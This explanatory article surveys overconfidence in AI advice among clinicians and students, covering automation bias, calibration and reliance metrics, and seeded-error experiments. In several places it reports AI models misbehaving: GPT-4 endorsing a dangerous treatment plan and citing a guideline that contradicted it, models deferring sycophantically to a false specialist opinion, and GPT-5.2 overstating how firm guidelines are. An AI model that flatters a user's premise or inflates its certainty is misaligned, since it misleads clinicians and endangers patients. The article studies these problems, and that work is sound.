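# Overconfidence in AI advice among clinicians and students: causes, measurement and remedies

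## What overconfidence in AI advice is

Overconfidence in AI is the belief that an AI system's answers are right more often than they are. It matters in medicine and education because clinicians use the answers to treat patients and students learn from them. The systems involved today are mainly large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in fluent prose. ChatGPT runs on LLMs.

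Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) give an example of the problem in *Black Box Warning*. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a detailed plan to manage cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain, in a patient with HIV. They had no objection to much of the answer, which named a sensible test and a standard course of antifungal drugs. But two other items could have killed the patient. The plan started HIV treatment within two weeks of the antifungals, although a randomised trial had found more deaths among patients who started that early than among those who waited at least five weeks. For raised pressure in the skull, it listed drugs first and drainage of spinal fluid only "if necessary", although the treatment is drainage, not those drugs.

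These two items appeared in the same numbered list as the sound advice, in the same tone and at the same level of detail. A specialist in infectious diseases would have questioned them, but a doctor from another field or a student revising for an exam probably would not have.

Asking a second model did not help either. When Schwartz and colleagues gave the plan to GPT-4, a stronger model, its reply described the plan as "comprehensive and well-informed". When they asked for a reference on the timing of HIV treatment, GPT-4 cited World Health Organization guidelines that recommend strongly against starting so early. It changed its answer only after the questioner, who already knew the correct answer, brought up the trial.

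Both models are long out of date and current ones are far more capable, so the case is weak evidence of how often such errors happen now. It still shows the difficulty a reader faces when one occurs.

### Trust in the AI, trust in oneself, and what people do

People who write about this subject often run together what users believe about the AI, what they believe about themselves and how they act.

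Overconfidence in AI is the belief that a system is more accurate than it is. A doctor who thinks a chatbot gets nine in ten treatment questions right, when it gets seven in ten right, is overconfident in it whether or not she uses it. One wrong answer can't establish this, because confidence has to be compared with accuracy over many answers. The match between the two is called calibration.

People can become overconfident in themselves after using an AI, even if they judge the AI accurately. A student who reads a clear explanation, for example, may conclude that he understands the topic before he does. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes an experiment that seems to show something like this. Researchers from Queen Mary University of London and three other universities gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose. One group had only the cases,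 a second also had feedback from lecturers, a third had an AI diagnostic tool but no feedback, and a fourth had the tool and feedback from both it and lecturers. Students with both AI and human feedback did best. Those with the AI tool alone scored lowest and were the most confident in their own abilities. The account gives no scores or group sizes, so the effect could be large or small.

Reliance is behaviour. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A doctor who started HIV treatment early because of the meningitis plan would be overrelying. A doctor who spotted that mistake but rejected the whole plan, including one of the antifungal drugs, would be underrelying, and her patient might be no better off than the first doctor's.

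How a clinician acts on AI advice may not show how strongly she believes it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Her department's guideline directs her to an AI system that, she has good reason to think, diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of condition B, and 11% for eight rarer conditions together. She treats for A, but the patient has one of the rare conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous.

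She followed wrong advice, so this is overreliance, but she wasn't necessarily overconfident. If the system's percentages are accurate, about one patient in four with that result has something other than A, and she may have trusted the system exactly as much as its accuracy justified. A count of how often people follow bad advice therefore can't show, on its own, that they trust the AI too much. We also need to know how good the advice usually is and what other information they had.

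Automation bias, which concerns that second point, means giving automated advice so much weight that one dismisses contrary evidence or abandons one's own correct judgment. In the chest-pain story, the patient's history and symptoms broadly fitted condition A, so the doctor had little contrary evidence to dismiss. The case would be a clear example of automation bias if the heart tracing had clearly pointed to something else and she had dismissed it because of the 76%. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which means habitually monitoring a system poorly, especially one that rarely fails. Better models don't simply solve the problem of complacency, because people may watch a system less closely when it makes fewer mistakes.

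The resulting mistakes are either errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, or errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Schwartz and colleagues expected language models to cause both. Their example of commission is starting HIV treatment too early. Their example of omission involves a patient with a *Candida* yeast infection of the bloodstream, whose central venous catheter should be removed but is never mentioned by the AI.

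Omissions may be harder to notice with a chatbot than with older devices. When an alarm fails to go off, a careful user at least knows that it didn't. A chatbot's answer that leaves out the catheter can still look complete because it fills a page with correct advice.

### From the cockpit to the chatbot

The idea of automation bias predates chatbots and comes largely from aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews grew complacent and imperfect automated guidance impaired their decisions. Schwartz and colleagues quote Skitka and co-workers' argument that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information.

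Similar problems then appeared in medicine. In one study of electronic prescribing software, erroneous automatic alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. Another study looked at electrocardiogram machines, which print a diagnosis alongside the tracing of the heart's rhythm. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. In a third study, radiologists misclassified mammograms when what they believed was an AI program suggested the wrong category. Schwartz and colleagues cite all three results, which predate the use of language models in clinics.

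Relying on AI advice is not in itself a mistake. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with the standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses that trial alongside smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the software was wrong or missed a cancer. Both effects come from relying on the software, so a hospital that taught its radiologists to distrust it altogether would lose some of the benefit.

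Language models changed the form of the advice. A laboratory analyser gives the doctor a number to interpret. Modern AI systems, as Sánchez points out, supply the interpretation, which enters the doctor's deliberation directly. AI systems before language models mostly gave that interpretation without explanation, as an alert, a label or a percentage. The junior doctor in the chest-pain story sees 76% and has no way to ask why. A language model will explain the mechanism of the disease, cite a guideline and answer as many follow-up questions as the user asks.

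Giving reasons ought to be an improvement because a person can check them, but the model generates them in the same way as the answer, so a wrong answer can come with a rationale as polished as a right one. The guideline that GPT-4 cited for early HIV treatment is an example. In a test with radiology questions, only 13.7% of the references that GPT-3.5 produced were both genuine and relevant.

AI advice can be wrong even when its references are genuine. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that many US clinicians now use, answers medical questions with citations. A JAMA editorial on the platform warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the AI has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for doctors.

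Unlike tools that only display a percentage, language models also tend to go along with whatever the question assumes. When the questioner in the meningitis case gave the wrong year for the trial, GPT-4 repeated the wrong year in the text of its reply but gave the right one in the reference. In a separate test, ChatGPT did not challenge a request for antibiotic tablets to send home a patient with a bloodstream infection. Schwartz and colleagues expected clinicians to question such answers least when the answers are convenient, for instance when a bed is needed.

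### Clinicians and students

AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises what the AI system has drafted. A student with an AI-written explanation has much the same job. Both need knowledge of the subject to judge a text they did not write.

The clinician normally has that knowledge and also carries the liability. Schwartz and colleagues report that, according to legal scholars, courts can probably hold physicians liable for harm if they follow AI recommendations that depart from the standard of care. Holm and colleagues explain that under ordinary negligence principles, the junior doctor is at fault if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision, even though her own department told her to use the system and trust it. They suggest that overruling the system may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague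 on the telephone. Doctors are well aware of their legal risk. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would increase physicians' trust in AI.

A student who relies on AI while still learning may never gain the knowledge needed to notice its mistakes, although a misunderstood concept won't get the student sued and usually harms no patient. Among physicians, 70% told the AMA that they were concerned about medical students and residents losing skills through AI, while 28% were concerned about losing their own. Among those with under ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills.

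### How many people use it

The AMA polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 72% used AI for at least one purpose at work, up from 48% in 2024. The poll's headline figure of 81% also includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share two years earlier, and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November, more than half of physicians in another survey used AI daily. Doximity, which ran that survey, offers doctors its own AI tools.

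Usage records are better evidence than polls, and the two agree. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA analysis of about 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used OpenEvidence. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Physicians asked about treatment far more often than diagnosis, but most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so the reliability of the answers in the most common use is not well established. The analysis measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

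The records weaken the assumption that clinicians can fall back on expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. A surgeon asking about a rash is closer to a student in expertise than her title suggests. Relative to their share of the workforce, the heaviest users were physicians within ten years of graduation, followed by residents and fellows, who are still in training.

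Stephenson and Armstrong draw on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, sponsored by a supplier of AI study tools. In the poll, 95% of students used AI in some way, up from 66% two years before, and 94% had used it for assessed work. The most common use in assessed work was to have concepts explained (61%), which is also where students are least able to spot errors. Over a third relied more on AI than on textbooks, lecture notes and other traditional sources, and 8% rarely used traditional sources at all.

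The share of these students who named false results as a reason to use AI less fell from 51% in the previous year's poll to 35% in the latest one. The models improved over the same period, so some of that drop in caution may be justified. The poll did not test whether the students could recognize false results.

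## How overconfidence in AI advice is measured

To tell whether someone is overconfident in an AI system, researchers need to know how confident the person was in each of many answers and whether each answer was right. They can also measure the model's own confidence by asking it to rate its confidence in each answer, and experiments on the calibration gap compare the person's confidence with the model's. Many medical studies measure only the model's confidence, which is much cheaper than recruiting doctors.

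### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. It gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% for the other 50, of which 55% are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and by 5 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

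Here the *n* answers fall into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Bin *m* holds *n*ₘ answers, accₘ is the share that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. For the chatbot, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, compared with zero for perfect calibration.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence along the bottom, accuracy up the side and one point for each bin. The points of a perfectly calibrated source lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident source lie below it. The diagram shows whether a source is overconfident or underconfident, but the ECE does not, because it ignores the sign of each gap. A chatbot that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE as one that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, although only the second invites too much trust.

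Calibration concerns groups of answers, but a user usually wants to know whether to check the answer on the screen. That depends on discrimination, meaning whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which many papers write as AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

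$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

In the example, 56% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have a confidence rating of 90%, which gives an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A source's confidence ratings can be perfectly calibrated without helping users identify its errors. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer, its ECE is zero and its AUC is 0.5. Users learn how much to trust it overall, but not which answers are more likely to be wrong. A chatbot that gave 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUC despite poor calibration, but few users would notice the one-point difference.

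In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found something close to the first case in Jais, a small open model built for Arabic. On English medical exam questions with four options, Jais got 36.9% right and had an ECE of 0.242. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This evens out the probabilities without changing which option ranks first. The ECE fell to 0.042, because most of the new confidence figures were close to the model's overall accuracy. But the AUC was only 0.60, so the model's confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5, another small model, had an AUC of 0.73 on the same questions. Its error rate was 43.9% overall, but 9.8% on the 20% of questions on which it was most confident.

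The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in an answer, *c*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a source that gives 50% every time scores 0.25. The chatbot in the example also scores exactly 0.25, so by this measure its confidence figures are worth no more than a permanent "50%". Real models can do worse. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), which tested models on heart tracings, Gemini was on average 93.9% confident when it was right and 92.7% confident when it was wrong, and its Brier score was 0.400. ChatGPT scored 0.230. (Some papers add up the squared distances over all the answer options, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable.)

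Together, the Brier score and the ECE can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude's ECE was three times Gemini's (0.251 against 0.083), but their Brier scores were almost equal (0.104 and 0.109). If Claude had overstated its accuracy by 25 points throughout, its Brier score would have been around 0.25 or worse. So Claude was probably underconfident, which fits its confidence ratings: it rated 112 of its 200 answers as low or moderate confidence, against 72 for Gemini.

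Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the confidence score will be used. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, recommends choosing a confidence method for its discrimination if the system will use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, and for its calibration if clinicians will see the score. The method that discriminated best in that test was among the worst calibrated on several models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that good calibration and good discrimination did not always go together across medical specialties, and concluded that evaluators need to measure accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately.

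### How well calibrated the models are

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
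| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The more accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident throughout.

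Some of that spread may be noise. With 100 questions in a specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence every time would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several bins. Boie and colleagues also didn't control for how hard the questions were. The questions come from a public collection, so some may have been in the models' training data. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) guards against this on the Spanish medical residency exam by reporting results for the 2025 exam separately from those for older exams. Candidates sat the 2025 exam after all four tested models had been released.

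Newer models have since replaced all six in the table, but calibration is still a problem. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026. The models had to name the most likely diagnosis in 200 dental radiology cases without answer options. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but their accuracy was 58.8%. The ECE was 0.309, almost equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.323, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

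Geduk and colleagues then repeated each case with an added statement that a specialist had found it consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 35.5%, but confidence fell only to 76.7%, and the ECE rose to 0.412. The models had been about 3.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but this difference was no longer detectable once the false opinion was added. The researchers asked in Turkish and left the models' extended reasoning modes off, so the models may not have performed at their best.

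The kind of task seems to affect calibration at least as much as the model's age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model in Boie and colleagues' test, but its first stated confidence had an ECE of 0.340 on the ultrasound cases in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026). An ECE from exam questions is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same model's confidence in other work.

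### Why an ECE of 0.10 is not one confident error in ten

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. That doesn't follow, because the ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, not the number of errors. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 and no errors. A model that gives 60% every time and is right half the time has the same ECE, but none of its wrong answers has high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 90% every time has an ECE of zero, although one in ten of its answers is wrong at 90% confidence.

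If a model is overconfident in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) can't be larger than its share of wrong answers, because confidence can't go above 100%. Gemini 2.5 comes close to that limit, with an ECE of 0.094 and 9.6% of its answers wrong. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence must have been almost 100%, and it must have been confident in nearly all of its wrong answers. Those confident errors would still be slightly under one in ten of its answers, and finding them requires the accuracy figure as well as the ECE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower ECE but got more answers wrong, at 11.4%.

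Measuring how often a model is confidently wrong requires counting those cases directly and choosing what to divide by. In the chatbot example, 15 of the 100 answers were wrong but stated with 90% confidence. That is 15% of all answers, 30% of the high-confidence answers and 40% of the wrong answers.

The choice of measure makes a large difference in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026). Three models answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Of the answers with clinically significant errors, 88.4% had a confidence of 8 or more, but the models rated nearly all their answers that highly. Among those high-confidence answers, 16.1% were wrong or incomplete for GPT-4o mini, 5.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.0% for Grok 4. These rates were about the same as each model's overall failure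 rate, so a patient could learn almost nothing from a high score about whether an answer was correct and complete.

A low score may have been more informative. Claude scored 10 of its 26 serious errors below 8, while the paper's figures imply that it scored fewer than one in twenty of all its answers that low. Twenty-six errors are too few to rely on, and the models are old. Another AI model did most of the grading, though radiologists checked a tenth of the answers and agreed with about nine in ten of its grades.

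Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, studied how GPT-5.2 words its advice, using 59 recommendations from European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. Guideline panels grade recommendations as strong or weak, and a weak one leaves room for the doctor's judgment and the patient's wishes. The researchers wrote a short case for each recommendation and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. Three experts then judged whether the advice matched the guideline and whether its wording was as firm as the recommendation's grade warranted.

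The advice matched in 54 of the 59 cases (91.5%), but the wording was suitable in only 44 (74.6%). For weak recommendations, it was suitable in 5 of 15. This last result is the most informative, because a model that always used firm wording would do well on strong recommendations regardless of the evidence. When the researchers told the model to account for the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, the wording was suitable in 56 of the 59 cases.

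In that study, "calibration" means how well the wording matches the strength of a recommendation, and neither ECE nor AUC would detect a mismatch. A model can reproduce a weak recommendation, get full marks for accuracy and still leave a doctor believing that the question is settled. The numbers are small, though, and the experts, who knew how strong each recommendation was, answered only yes or no.

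### What people do with the advice

Poorly calibrated advice does harm only if people act on it, so researchers observe what people decide. Asking people how much they trust the system is a weak way to measure whether they act on its advice, since they may report high trust simply because the system agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

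The usual method is to record a person's first decision, show them the AI's advice and then record their final decision. For example, a doctor might judge 100 yes-or-no cases this way. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 55 cases and both wrong in 10. In 20 cases she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 12 of them. In the other 15 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she switches in 6. She never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her. Her results on the common measures are as follows.

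| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 83 of 100 (83%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Final decisions that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Rejection of right advice | Final decisions against right advice, out of all right advice | 8 of 75 (11%) |
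| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice, out of cases where she began wrong and the AI was right | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first decisions she kept, out of those the AI contradicted | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The agreement and switch fractions, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines along with RAIR and RSR, show how much the advice influenced her but not whether she was right to follow it. The next two measures take correctness into account, and they make her look far more prone to overreliance than to underreliance. But in 10 of the 16 cases where she "accepted" wrong advice, she had made the same mistake before she saw it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, we can't infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Among the disagreements alone, she wrongly gave way in 6 of 15 cases and wrongly held out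 in 8 of 20, or 40% each.

A reported rate of overreliance can mean quite different things in different papers. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 relative self-reliance (RSR). Many reported several of these measures.

When the answer is a number, such as a patient's risk, researchers can use the weight of advice:

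$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor puts the risk of a blood clot at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) groups this measure with the switch fraction, as both describe how much people rely on AI, not whether they should.

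Asking people for a decision before they see the AI's advice may make them think harder than they otherwise would. It may also not match real use, since a doctor who types a question into a chatbot may not have an answer yet. For data without first decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case but only 10% of the advised group do, then about three quarters of those who would have disagreed went along with it. This method works for groups but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

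RAIR and RSR are most useful together, because either one is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

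People's accuracy can improve even if they become no better at judging the AI's advice. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and people follow one percentage point more of its advice, good and bad alike. They gain 0.75 points of accuracy and lose 0.25. If the AI were wrong half the time, the gain and the loss would cancel out.

### Experiments with seeded errors

That last figure is plausible, because in many experiments the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. They insert mistakes, known as seeded errors, into its advice and see whether people catch them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians each worked through six cases, and for one group the advice contained serious errors in three of the six. In a mammogram experiment, the supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases.

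Seeding errors gives a trial enough wrong advice to study. Forty-four physicians with six cases each make 264 decisions, and if the advice were wrong 5% of the time, only about 13 of those decisions would involve an error. Seeding also separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the case. A real model's mistakes may fall on unusual cases, as Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, and people might do badly on those cases anyway. If a trial randomly gives physicians right or wrong advice on the same case, a difference in their answers comes from the advice. A seeded-error trial can therefore show that wrong advice causes mistakes, and it can compare how well different people resist it or how well different interfaces help them resist it.

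The share of wrong advice that people follow can't show how often AI misleads them in practice, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If doctors follow 40% of wrong advice, they follow it in 200 of every 1,000 decisions when half of all advice is wrong, but in 20 when 5% is wrong. The AI's error rate also changes the balance of benefit and harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, an AI that was wrong half the time would improve accuracy by about 4 points, and one that was wrong 5% of the time would improve it by more than 12.

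But the effects may change when errors are rare, because people may treat the advice differently. Matzen and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to find a letter T among similar L shapes while a simulated AI drew boxes around supposed Ts. In one experiment, its accuracy varied between participants from 50% to 95%. Sometimes it drew a box around an L when the image contained no T, a mistake that anyone could catch by looking inside the box. Participants caught fewer of these mistakes when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50%, which suggests that they had stopped checking.

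If doctors behave the same way, a trial in which half the advice is wrong would underestimate how readily they accept the occasional error of a good system. But the evidence is mixed. In some comparisons from two later experiments with the same puzzle, participants caught more of the false boxes when the AI was more accurate.

Matzen and colleagues also measured overconfidence itself by asking participants at the end how often the AI had been right. Among those whose AI was right half the time, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. When the AI was right, both groups did equally well. Overconfidence may have made people careless, or people who didn't check the AI's answers may have overestimated it because they noticed fewer of its errors.

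Researchers can use real AI advice, with whatever mistakes it contains, instead of choosing an error rate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second percentage is low partly because those cases include ones where the AI agreed with the team, so it doesn't measure how often teams gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

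The participants matter as well as the error rate. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Someone paid two dollars to find a letter T has less reason to check the AI than a doctor with a patient, but usually has more time.

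## The view that models should say how sure they are

A busy doctor can't check every answer from a chatbot, but she could check the doubtful ones if she knew which they were. Many researchers want the model to supply that information. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option before it prints one. It may print "C" whether the probability of C is 46% or 99%, and the explanation that follows can sound the same in both cases. Experiments show that answers with lower probabilities are wrong more often, so these probabilities could warn users, who don't see them.

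Changing how a few companies' models word their answers is also more practical than teaching millions of clinicians and students to be more careful. Better models will still need to say how sure they are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that some questions are unanswerable, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, so even an excellent model will sometimes have to guess or admit that it doesn't know.

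### How much of a model's uncertainty reaches users

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information users pick up. They recruited 301 US adults online. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models are now several generations out of date.

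For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these figures. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. This let the researchers compare the model's confidence with the participants' confidence in the same answers.

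In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models produced by default. Judged by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the users' did:

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Exam | 0.746 | 0.602 |
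| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues included many hard questions so as to cover every level of model confidence about equally, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident. The AUCs are a fairer comparison because users and models rated the same answers.

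The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the explanations. The researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants had the least confidence in "not sure" answers and the most in "sure" ones. They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore trust a chatbot that writes long answers by default more than its accuracy justifies.

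In that experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, so a participant could read "I am sure" above an answer to which the model had given 30%. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflected its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. For all three models, users' confidence in this subset was better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that people can use such wording. But nobody in the study used a model whose wording matched its confidence throughout. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more or stop noticing it.

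Matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers. In the exam experiments, they chose an option after reading the model's answer, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even when the wording correctly signalled doubt, most participants didn't know enough to find a better answer.

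A clinician who reads "I am not sure" can look up the guideline, order a test or call a colleague. The participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so their results don't show that such a warning would be useless in a clinic, but they do suggest it would be less useful to a student who has nothing else to consult. Knowing something about the subject may not be enough, since participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower.

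### Why models sound surer than they are

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, favours accurate probabilities. If a model's high probabilities are all too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so further training will tend to lower them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models usually come out of pretraining fairly well calibrated. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some of a model's responses over others.

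*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy on exam questions by an average of 3.7 points, but it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Putting the questions in chat format added almost 0.03 to the ECE. The smallest Gemma model's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. The loss of calibration therefore comes mainly from this tuning, so different training might avoid it.

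Part of the problem is how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so it scores better by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

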